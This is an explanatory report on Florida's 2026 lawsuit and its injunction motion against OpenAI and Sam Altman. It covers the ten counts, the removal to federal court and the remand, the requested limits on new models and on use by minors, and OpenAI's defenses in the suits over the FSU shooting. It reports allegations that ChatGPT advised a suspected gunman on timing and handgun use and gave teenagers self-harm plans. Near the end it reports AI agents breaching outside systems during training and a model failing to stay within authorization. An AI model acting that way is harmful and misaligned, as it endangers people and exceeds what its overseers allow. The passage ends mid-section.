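# Florida's request for a court order stopping OpenAI from developing new AI models

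## What is Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI about?

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails, and to keep minors off ChatGPT. He made the request on 28 September 2026, in a lawsuit the state filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The case is in the Highlands County circuit court, part of Florida's main trial court system, and no ruling on the request is publicly known.

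Florida has asked for a temporary injunction, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026). A temporary injunction is a court order that makes a party do something, or stop doing it, until the court decides the case. Federal courts call this a preliminary injunction. The order has to serve claims that are already before the court, so this report explains the lawsuit first.

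### From an investigation to a lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 Uthmeier announced on X that Florida was investigating OpenAI. He wrote that the company's activities had hurt children, endangered Americans and "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting" (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). A gunman had killed two people and injured six at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025. The scope of the inquiry was unclear when Uthmeier announced it. He said only that subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) would be "forthcoming" (WUWF, 2026).

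Florida's investigation of OpenAI became a criminal one on 21 April, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Prosecutors had by then made a first review of the chat logs between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting. Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. Uthmeier said ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Because it is not a person, prosecutors are investigating whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility for what ChatGPT wrote.

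Investigators subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on when the company reports possible crimes to the police. They also asked for organization charts, a list of the employees working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. Most of these records concern what OpenAI's staff were supposed to do when a user seemed dangerous. The Florida Attorney General's Office said the investigation was still open when the state sued in June (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

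In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, when the student union was busiest, and what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. ChatGPT allegedly replied that an attack with fewer victims could still draw national coverage if it took place at a major college, and that Friday evenings were an active time at the union. Minutes before the shooting, the state says, ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun.

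Much of this is second-hand. For most of the exchanges, the state's lawyers cite a complaint that one victim's widow filed in federal court in May 2026, rather than the logs that prosecutors had read in April. The quotations may well be accurate, but they are still allegations. OpenAI has argued in a private suit that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

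### Whom the state is suing, and on what facts

The complaint of 1 June is 83 pages long and has the case number 2026-CA-000295. Florida is the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). The lawsuit is civil and separate from the criminal investigation, so it can lead to payments and court orders but not a conviction.

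Besides Altman, the defendants are five OpenAI entities, all Delaware companies with their main offices in San Francisco. According to the state, the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC is the overarching for-profit company, which builds and markets the products. OpenAI OpCo manages the ChatGPT subscription business, OpenAI Holdings owns the core intellectual property, and OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent. The state describes each entity's role in bringing ChatGPT to Floridians because a Florida court has power over an out-of-state defendant only if that defendant has sufficient ties to Florida. For Altman, it relies on his own conduct, alleging that he personally chose which features went into production and directed safety policy. The tie to Highlands County is weaker, based on the state's claim that thousands of ChatGPT's millions of Florida users live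 there.

Florida mainly alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither. The state's lawyers quote an OpenAI post on LinkedIn saying that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". They counter this claim with many pieces of evidence, including a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group whose researchers posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning, then detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury. The lawyers also describe several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot.

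One of the state's allegations concerns how OpenAI develops its models, not only how it sells them. The state alleges that in early 2024, OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a new model and moved the launch of its own, GPT-4o, to the day before. According to the complaint, OpenAI spent one week on testing that needed months, and Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state says that Raine and several other people named in the complaint used this model. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026). That makes the episode somewhat weaker evidence of what the company is doing now.

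The complaint's footnotes cite press reports (above all a long *New Yorker* article from April 2026), published studies, OpenAI's own web pages and other people's lawsuits, but no internal document that Florida obtained by subpoena. Except for those about the defendants' public statements, the state makes its allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a party believes something but does not claim to know it first-hand. This is normal at the start of a case, when the state has yet to prove its allegations.

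### The ten counts

The lawsuit makes ten separate legal claims, called counts, and each could succeed or fail without most of the others. The first four are brought under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's consumer protection law.

In Count I, Florida accuses OpenAI of unfair practices. A practice is unfair under the act if it goes against settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. The state's examples include offering ChatGPT to children without checking their age, building in features that encourage compulsive use, and releasing a dangerous product without adequate safety testing.

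Count II alleges unconscionable practices, but the allegations fit this claim less closely. Florida defines unconscionability as requiring both a lack of meaningful choice and contract terms that unreasonably favor one side. It says users must take OpenAI's terms or leave them, which addresses the first requirement. For the second, it argues that OpenAI misled users about safety and left out safety features, but it does not identify an unreasonable term.

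In Count III, the state accuses OpenAI of deception, which means a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. As examples, the state lists OpenAI's assurances about safety and testing, its claims that ChatGPT can handle complex tasks, and the chatbot's tendency to write as though it had feelings.

Count IV later caused the most procedural trouble. It relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. A violation of another law against unfair or deceptive practices also violates FDUTPA, so Florida can plead a COPPA violation as a state claim. Florida alleges that ChatGPT starts collecting data as soon as a conversation begins, before the user has opened an account, and that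 a child can register with a false date of birth. COPPA applies to services directed to children and to operators with actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's data. Florida infers OpenAI's knowledge largely from widespread reporting that preteens use chatbots, but OpenAI could fairly reply that such reporting doesn't show it knew a particular user was a child.

The other six counts do not depend on FDUTPA:

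- Negligence and gross negligence (Counts V and VI). OpenAI and Altman owed the public reasonable care in designing, testing and selling ChatGPT, the state says, and failed to take it. Gross negligence is the more serious charge: that they knew of the danger and consciously disregarded it. The rushed launch of GPT-4o is the main example.
- Strict liability for a defective design and for failure to warn (Counts VII and VIII). Strict liability makes the maker of an unreasonably dangerous product pay for the harm it does, without proof of carelessness in the ordinary sense. It applies to products, and the state simply asserts that ChatGPT is one. OpenAI disputes that in the private suits over the shooting, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* shows.
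- Fraudulent misrepresentation (Count IX). This is the narrowest claim, and the only one that leaves Altman out. It concerns OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, on which the state says Florida consumers relied.
- Public nuisance (Count X). A public nuisance is a harm to the health, safety or peace of the community as a whole. Florida argues that the conduct described in the first nine counts adds up to one.

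Nuisance claims can be expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million order against Meta to abate a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million jury penalty. That case involved a different company and a different state's law, but New Mexico, like Florida, relied on state law alone.

### What the state wants from the court

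The complaint closes with a list of remedies. Florida asks for:

- a finding that the marketing, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance;
- a permanent order against the practices that break FDUTPA or the nuisance statutes;
- a permanent order against collecting data from children under 13 without notice to parents and their consent;
- a permanent order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them;
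- civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of FDUTPA;
- damages, including treble and punitive damages, and the state's legal costs.

Under the act, a violation can be willful even if the defendant did not know, but should have known, that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation, which the state does not specify. The state alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's Florida users are under 13. If a court counted just 10,000 children as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

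Nothing on the list would stop OpenAI from developing a model. The complaint is about how OpenAI designed and advertised a consumer product, and what that product did to the people who used it. A few parts of the complaint could support a wider order. The state includes inadequate safety testing among the unfair practices, and in the design-defect count it alleges that OpenAI and Altman released ChatGPT despite believing that it might lead to human extinction. In each FDUTPA count, the state also says that the public will suffer irreparable injury (harm that money paid after a trial could not repair) unless the court stops the defendants "temporarily and permanently". In the closing list, however, the state requests only permanent orders, along with the usual request for any further relief the court thinks appropriate.

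OpenAI responded publicly in June, when a spokesperson told Law360 that the company was adding safeguards for minors. The spokesperson pointed to a tool that predicts a user's age, a default setting for users whose age it cannot determine, and tools that help parents monitor how their children use AI. Speaking about the deaths, the spokesperson said that this work would not bring a child back, "but we're committed to getting this right". The response, as reported, did not address the allegations about rushed testing or about Altman.

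The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification or gatekeeping of any kind. OpenAI describes an age-prediction tool. Such a tool does not verify anyone's age, but if it works as OpenAI describes, the state is wrong that there is no gatekeeping at all.

### Two months in federal court

On 2 July OpenAI moved the case from state court to federal court, a step called removal. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. A defendant can remove a lawsuit that a federal court could have heard from the beginning, for example because it arises under federal law. OpenAI's ground for removal was COPPA, the federal children's online privacy law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*.

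Florida's lawyers anticipated this in paragraph 30 of the complaint, where they say that the state sues only under Florida law and disclaim any federal claim that a reader might find in it. That normally settles the matter, because plaintiffs may choose which law to sue under. But a narrow exception covers state claims that depend on a disputed and substantial question of federal law, and OpenAI made an argument of this kind. According to Tom's Hardware, the company argued that Count IV arises under federal law whatever the state calls it, and that applying COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" raises a novel question.

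On 10 July, the state asked Cannon to remand the case to state court and to award its costs. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the litigation, as Mealey's, a legal news service, reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). According to WQCS, the state argued that COPPA was only one of several theories behind the consumer protection claims, and that the complaint listed many unfair or deceptive practices unrelated to children's data. This argument is good for the lawsuit as a whole but weaker for Count IV, which has little basis apart from COPPA.

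Cannon sided with the state and sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's reported on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). She held that her court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims that rest on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply. Under that rare doctrine, a federal statute governs a field so completely that courts treat any state claim within it as a federal one. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption, the defense that federal law overrides a state rule, in the Highlands County court against some or all of what Florida wants.

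Florida could have asked the Highlands County court for an injunction in June, before OpenAI removed the case to federal court. It could not do so from July until the remand, because federal law bars a state court from acting on a case once the defendant has removed it and notified the court, unless the case is sent back. Florida could in principle have asked Judge Cannon for a preliminary injunction, but it would have been seeking a sweeping order from a judge who, by the state's own argument, had no power over the case. It filed its request in Highlands County 18 days after the remand was reported.

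## What did the attorney general ask the court to order?

Florida wants six things from the Highlands County court while the lawsuit is pending. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, and Rohrer (2026), in *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*, give similar accounts of the motion. Taken together, they show the state asking the court to stop OpenAI from:

- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
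- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT;
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- giving ChatGPT a human-like manner, including first-person language;
- having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged;
- "falsely advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate, or reliable".

The order would bind Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A court can fine or even jail a person for contempt if they disobey an injunction, so Altman would have a personal stake in whether OpenAI complied.

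Uthmeier presented the requests in a video on X the same day. "Stop calling it safe," he said. "Stop pretending it's human. Stop selling it to kids." He said that if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down, he could "join our ask to the court". Florida's lawyers similarly argue in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits.

### Was it an emergency request?

Florida requested a temporary injunction, "not an emergency injunction", according to a correction to the Axios story *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The first version, published earlier that day as *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, had used the word "emergency". The word is also in the headlines of *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) and *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order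 to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026).

The two terms suggest different procedures. Under Florida's court rules, a judge can issue a temporary injunction without notice to the other side only if the harm would come before that side could be heard. None of these reports says that Florida asked for an injunction without notice. The request is urgent in the ordinary sense that the state wants restrictions now, not after a trial that could be years away.

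### The condition on new models

The reported request is for a conditional stop, although headlines called it a "halt" or a "freeze". Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, describes a temporary stop until additional safety measures are in place. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* says that OpenAI could not develop new models "without independent safety approvals". OpenAI could therefore continue development if it met the condition, but the order would amount to a halt if nobody was able or willing to confirm that it had.

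It is hard to tell what the condition requires. Uthmeier used the phrase "independent safety guardrails" in his video. Reporters have described the motion as requesting "third-party guardrails" (Law360) and independent safety "mechanisms" (Rohrer). *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) uses the phrase "approved third-party protections". The motion itself may be more precise than these summaries, but the differences would matter a great deal in an order. OpenAI could install a guardrail or mechanism, such as an outside company's software for monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction), but someone else would have to grant approval and could refuse.

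None of these accounts gives a definition, names who would judge the guardrails or sets a standard for them. The judge could leave the decision to an outside testing group, state officials or a court-appointed expert. It is also unclear whether an assessor paid by OpenAI would count as independent. A Florida injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so the judge would have to settle at least some of these questions before signing one.

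The order's reach would also depend on what counts as a "new model." According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. At that pace, an order covering every numbered update would affect the company almost constantly. An order covering only frontier models, the most advanced ones, would let OpenAI keep adjusting its older and smaller systems. Wheatley says the request targets OpenAI's frontier models, while Law360 and Rohrer refer more broadly to AI models.

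The reports also don't say whether the order would cover training, testing or only release. The complaint's list of what the defendants do with ChatGPT includes "design", "develop", "test" and "distribute" as separate activities. If the state's lawyers use "develop" in the same way in the motion, the order would apply well before release and would probably cover training.

A ban on training would create a practical problem, since an outside evaluator cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The ban would have to depend on how OpenAI trained the model, such as whether it kept the model away from the open internet or let outsiders examine partly trained versions. A ban on release would be simpler to run because the evaluator could test the finished model, but OpenAI could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. Much of the motion's evidence is about AI agents that broke into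 other organizations' computer systems, which an unreleased model could also do.

If the judge had granted the request the next day, OpenAI's most advanced work might not have changed much at first. The company had announced on Friday 25 September that it had paused training its most capable models. On the day of the filing, it also canceled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, Wheatley reports. The order would first have affected any other new models it was building. The larger change would have been that OpenAI could no longer decide alone when to end the pause. It had said it would resume when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards in place".

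This is the only request that OpenAI could not carry out for Florida alone. It trains a model once and offers it to users everywhere, so stopping the training to protect Floridians would stop it for everyone. A narrower order could bar OpenAI from offering Floridians any model developed without the guardrails but let it build and sell that model elsewhere. None of the reports describes the request as limited in this way. Whether a Florida court has the power to issue the wider order is a separate legal question.

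### Minors and their data

Florida also wants the court to end access to ChatGPT for everyone in the state under 18. The reports mention no exception for teenagers whose parents agree or for use in schools.

To comply, OpenAI would need to know whether each user was in Florida and whether that user was an adult. It can estimate location from an internet address, although users can disguise it. Age is harder to determine because people can use ChatGPT without an account, so the company would probably have to put an age check in front of the free version or make Florida users log in. Its existing age-prediction tool will sometimes mistake an adult for a minor. According to Mind Matters (2026), a commentary site critical of such checks, the adult then has to send a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an identity-verification company. The ban would therefore burden adults in Florida too, and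 the burden would grow if the court treated every minor who got through as a violation, because OpenAI would then have good reason to check nearly everyone.

The request about children under 13 is much closer to existing law. In the complaint, the state set conditions for collecting these children's data, drawn from the rules under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. Besides giving parents notice and getting their consent, OpenAI would have to:

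- let parents review the information and refuse its further use;
- let a child use ChatGPT without disclosing more than is reasonably necessary;
- have reasonable procedures to keep the information confidential and secure.

The "other safeguards" that Stan mentions are probably the same conditions or similar ones. OpenAI would have to keep a young child's conversations out of its records and training data until a parent agreed. That would affect ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details from one conversation for use in later ones. According to the complaint, this feature was on by default, and OpenAI's default settings also let the company use conversations to improve the product.

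COPPA already imposes these duties nationwide on the services it covers. If it covers ChatGPT, the injunction would mainly let Florida enforce them faster, by going straight to the judge over a violation. OpenAI could apply the new procedures only in Florida, though one system for the whole country might be easier to run.

The two requests overlap. If no minor could use ChatGPT, OpenAI would have hardly any data from children under 13 to collect. The narrower request would still matter if a child got past the age check, or if the judge thought a ban on all minors went too far.

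### How ChatGPT writes and how OpenAI advertises it

OpenAI could fairly quickly stop ChatGPT from writing "I". A chatbot's developer gives it standing instructions before each conversation, and OpenAI could add one against first-person language and could limit it to users in Florida. Chatbots don't follow such instructions perfectly, so ChatGPT would still write "I" at times.

The wider request, that ChatGPT stop seeming human, is much harder to satisfy. The state itself says in the complaint that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to hold human-like conversations. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which people chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a real person, and more often picked GPT-4.5 as the human. Removing one pronoun might not change that result much. A more thorough change could require further training, and the retrained system might count as a new model, which OpenAI could not develop without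 the guardrails.

The request about prolonging conversations has a similar difficulty. The obvious target is the question or offer of more help that often ends a chatbot's reply. But some questions are necessary. A chatbot can't give useful advice about a tax deadline, for example, without asking where the user lives. The order would need to distinguish these from questions meant only to keep the user typing. It might also cover the memory feature, which the state blames in the complaint for drawing users "further and further into engagement".

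Because the advertising request includes the word "falsely", OpenAI could still describe ChatGPT as reliable at a task if that was true. Uthmeier left the word out in his video, where he demanded "no more calling this product safe, accurate or reliable". An order worded that way would forbid true statements as well as false ones.

The complaint cites a campaign that portrayed ChatGPT as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm, including by diagnosing problems with the crops. It also cites Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state objects that the company's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong, so the order would probably require OpenAI to withdraw some of them or add warnings. OpenAI could buy different advertisements for Florida, but posts on LinkedIn and X are visible everywhere, so changing them to comply with the order would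 also change what people in other states see.

### What is new since the complaint

Some of the requests repeat remedies that Florida sought in June, while others go further.

| Request in the motion | Closest remedy in the complaint |
|---|---|
| No new models without independent safety guardrails | None that mentions developing models |
| No use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida | None; even children under 13 could use it on the conditions above |
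| No data from children under 13 without parental consent | The same, as a permanent order |
| No human-like manner | Only the general order against practices that violate FDUTPA, the state consumer protection law, or the nuisance statutes |
| No prolonging of conversations | Only the same general order |
| No false advertising of safety, accuracy or reliability | A permanent order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them |

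The state had already complained in June about the designs covered by its requests on ChatGPT's manner and on engagement, but it now specifies what OpenAI would have to change. The ban on minors goes further than the June complaint, which OpenAI could have met on this point by checking ages and asking parents for permission. The state now wants 17-year-olds off the service too.

Of the requested orders, the limit on new models goes furthest beyond the June complaint. The closest argument in that complaint was in the design-defect count, where the state said OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by listening to its own scientists about testing and by not dissolving its safety teams. Those are internal checks on a product OpenAI meant to release, while the motion would bring in outsiders, probably before a product existed.

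That count is also an awkward basis for an injunction because the state seeks only damages under it, as it does under the negligence, failure-to-warn and misrepresentation counts. Florida requests court orders under its consumer protection and nuisance claims, so the limit on new models has to rest mainly on those. The consumer protection claims include inadequate safety testing as an unfair practice, but the state describes the aim of the lawsuit as stopping such practices "in the State of Florida". Under the nuisance claim, the state gives a non-exhaustive list of harms: self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction and cognitive decline. These affect people who talk to the chatbot or those around them. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers causes a different kind of harm, and Florida would have to show that its June claims cover it.

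## How has OpenAI answered, and what has the court done?

OpenAI responded to the motion in a short press statement the day Florida filed it. As of early December 2026, more than two months later, there is no publicly known written opposition from OpenAI, hearing date or ruling. The best guide to how OpenAI might defend itself is the private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, in which it has argued in federal court that it should not be liable.

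### OpenAI's statement

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Axios in a statement that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He said OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

The objection to singling out one company has some merit as policy, since rivals could keep building models while OpenAI waited for outsiders to approve its guardrails. It is weaker as a legal defense, because a judge can generally bind only the parties to a case and those acting with them, and a company sued over its own conduct usually can't avoid an order by showing that its competitors do the same. Pusateri was in effect asking for legislation, which the Highlands County court can't pass.

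The quoted remarks do not address any of the six requests. They also leave open whether OpenAI would accept independent guardrails voluntarily. Uthmeier had invited Altman to join the state's request, but there is no public sign that Altman did.

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra that same day for its own reasons. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. In other words, the model did not stick reliably enough to what it was allowed to do. In court, OpenAI could argue that its internal checks work without a judge's help, while Florida could argue that the company's newest model had failed OpenAI's own test.

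### The case since 28 September

In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of technology policy, still listed the September motion as the latest event. It gave the status as "under deliberation", but the tracker gives the same status to the filing of the complaint in June, so the label does not show that a judge had heard the arguments and was weighing them. The entry also omits the removal to federal court and the remand, so it could easily have missed a brief or a scheduling order.

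Florida has almost certainly not won an order stopping OpenAI from developing models, because such an order would have made national headlines within hours and no outlet has reported one. A denial would probably have drawn coverage too. But news outlets often ignore routine filings, so OpenAI may have filed an opposition or a motion to dismiss that no outlet has reported.

The delay also doesn't suggest that the judge has rejected the request. A motion in a Florida circuit court can wait until the side that filed it arranges a hearing. In an unrelated case against Governor Ron DeSantis and others, the plaintiff asked the Pinellas County Circuit Court to consider an emergency request without a hearing. In its *Order on the Verified Emergency Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2026), the court refused and told him to schedule one, with notice to all parties. It did not decide on the injunction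 itself. Highlands County is in a different judicial circuit, where scheduling practices may differ. The state's lawyers may not have set a hearing yet, or the two sides may have agreed on a timetable.

OpenAI could also have tried to return to federal court. Federal law bars appeals from most remand orders that rest on a lack of jurisdiction. But it allows a second removal within 30 days if a new paper, such as a motion, first shows a ground for federal jurisdiction. Walker and Lotz report that Florida alleges in the motion that OpenAI violates COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. OpenAI could have argued that this was a new federal claim, but the argument would have been weak because Judge Cannon had just rejected its earlier one about COPPA. The 30 days would have ended in late October, and no second removal is publicly known.

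### Was there another filing in November?

No separate November filing is publicly known. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) might suggest one, especially in a copy saved on 12 November, but the radio station WUSF published this News Service of Florida story on 29 September. WLRN had already published the news service's report on 28 September as *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026), which dates the filing to that Monday. Both stories are about the September motion, which was "new" only relative to the June complaint.

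### The private suits over the shooting

At least four people have sued OpenAI in federal court over the shooting at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued in May. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). She is suing both the OpenAI companies and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges.

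Two more suits followed in July, one by Madison Askins (2026) and one by Elizabeth Mall, each titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. Both name Altman as a defendant, as Florida's suit does. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August.

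The state's lawyers relied largely on Joshi's complaint, and Askins opens hers by quoting Uthmeier, so these suits and the state's are not independent evidence of what ChatGPT wrote.

OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss several of the suits. To decide such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so OpenAI's arguments at this stage are mostly about law. Some of those arguments would help it against Florida much more than others.

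### Factual information and someone else's crime

By late October, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, Law360 reported. According to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026), the company had already said publicly before Florida sued that ChatGPT merely provided factual information and was not responsible for the shooting.

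The argument is familiar from older technologies. The publisher of a street map, for example, is not normally liable when a burglar uses the map. Reason, a libertarian magazine, took OpenAI's side in May, writing that ChatGPT seemed to have given "neutral information" in reply to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent".

That description is fair for some of the alleged exchanges. Anyone might ask when a student union is busy, and instructions for operating a handgun are easy to find. The description fits less well with the alleged conversation about how many victims an attack would need to draw national coverage. There, ChatGPT gave an assessment in reply to a question that should have raised suspicion, especially alongside the others.

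Against Florida, the argument would matter most to the two negligence counts, which require the state to connect OpenAI's carelessness to actual harm. It would also help OpenAI against the part of the nuisance claim that concerns violence. It would help little against the consumer protection claims, because whether an advertisement misled parents does not depend on who committed a shooting.

The argument is even less useful against the proposed limit on new models. To justify that limit, Florida relies heavily on incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents allegedly got into other organizations' systems. If the agents took the harmful steps themselves, OpenAI can't blame a user for misusing accurate information.

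### Knowledge and the duty to warn

In one suit, OpenAI also denied that it could have foreseen the attack or had a duty to warn, Law360 reported. Joshi says the company should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

OpenAI's own policy makes its position a little awkward, because the company does try to identify dangerous users and sometimes reports them. According to Claims Journal (2026), OpenAI has said that it notifies law enforcement when a conversation suggests "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that mental health experts help assess borderline cases. But a voluntary policy does not automatically create a legal duty, and OpenAI can argue that Ikner's conversations did not meet its threshold.

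This defense would not directly apply to Florida's failure-to-warn count. The private suits concern a warning to the authorities about one man, whereas Florida says OpenAI should have warned consumers about ChatGPT. A court could find that OpenAI had no duty to warn the authorities but did have a duty to warn consumers.

The state could also use the policy without proving that OpenAI had a duty to report dangerous users. If OpenAI told the public that it reports such users but did not, the statement could be deceptive under FDUTPA, the state's consumer protection law. The criminal investigators' subpoena for OpenAI's reporting policies covers much of the evidence that would show whether this happened, but it is not known whether the lawyers in the civil case can use those records.

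### Is ChatGPT a product?

OpenAI also argues in the three suits that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360. Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services or ideas. If ChatGPT is a service, the private plaintiffs lose their strict liability claims but can still try to prove negligence.

A federal judge in Florida has already considered a similar case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In July, she declined to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Her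 May decision was preliminary and does not bind the court hearing the shooting suits or the one in Highlands County.

If OpenAI persuades the judge that ChatGPT is not a product, that would defeat Counts VII and VIII of the state's lawsuit, on defective design and failure to warn. It would barely affect the motion, which has to rest mainly on other claims, and FDUTPA covers services as well as goods. OpenAI could therefore still face every restriction the state has requested.

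### Free speech

OpenAI may have more success with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. By mid-October, Joshi had told the federal court that the company couldn't use it to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If Joshi's complaint is that OpenAI built and released an unsafe system, she can say she is suing over a design decision, which is conduct rather than speech. OpenAI can reply that the design allegedly did harm only through the words ChatGPT produced.

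Garcia made a related argument in her case, saying that Character Technologies was asking the court to "radically expand First Amendment protections" beyond "expressions of human volition", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. On this view, a chatbot's output is not speech in the constitutional sense because no person chose the words. Conway refused to dismiss the claims on free speech grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, so the defendants could raise the point again.

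The defense would be stronger against Florida than against Joshi because courts are especially wary of orders that restrict speech in advance. Florida wants such an order, before any trial, to control what ChatGPT writes, while Joshi wants compensation for something that has already happened.

A free speech argument would help OpenAI more against some requests than others. The ban on first-person language is the most vulnerable because it directly regulates wording. A ban on use by minors would also raise serious questions, since minors have some right to receive information. The argument would be much weaker against the request on advertising because the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial claims. The request on children's data mainly concerns what the company collects. To use free speech against the limit on new models, OpenAI would probably have to argue that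 developing a model is a form of expression, which is a far less settled question.

### Altman's own defense

Altman could separately argue that he is not personally liable for harm from OpenAI's services. Character Technologies' co-founder Noam Shazeer made that argument about his own company in Garcia's case, Law360 reports. Under Florida law, executives are not responsible for everything their companies do, but they can be liable for wrongs in which they personally took part. The allegation that Altman overruled safety staff before the launch of GPT-4o is therefore very important to the case against him.

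## What evidence does the motion give that OpenAI's work is dangerous?

Florida's case for limiting new models relies mainly on four incidents in spring and summer 2026, in which AI agents got into other organizations' computer systems or tried to. Stan lists them as a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. The state also cites a news report that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

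This is good evidence that OpenAI lost track of what its agents were doing during training and testing, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT endangers the Floridians who use it, which is the main subject of the lawsuit.

### The breach of Hugging Face

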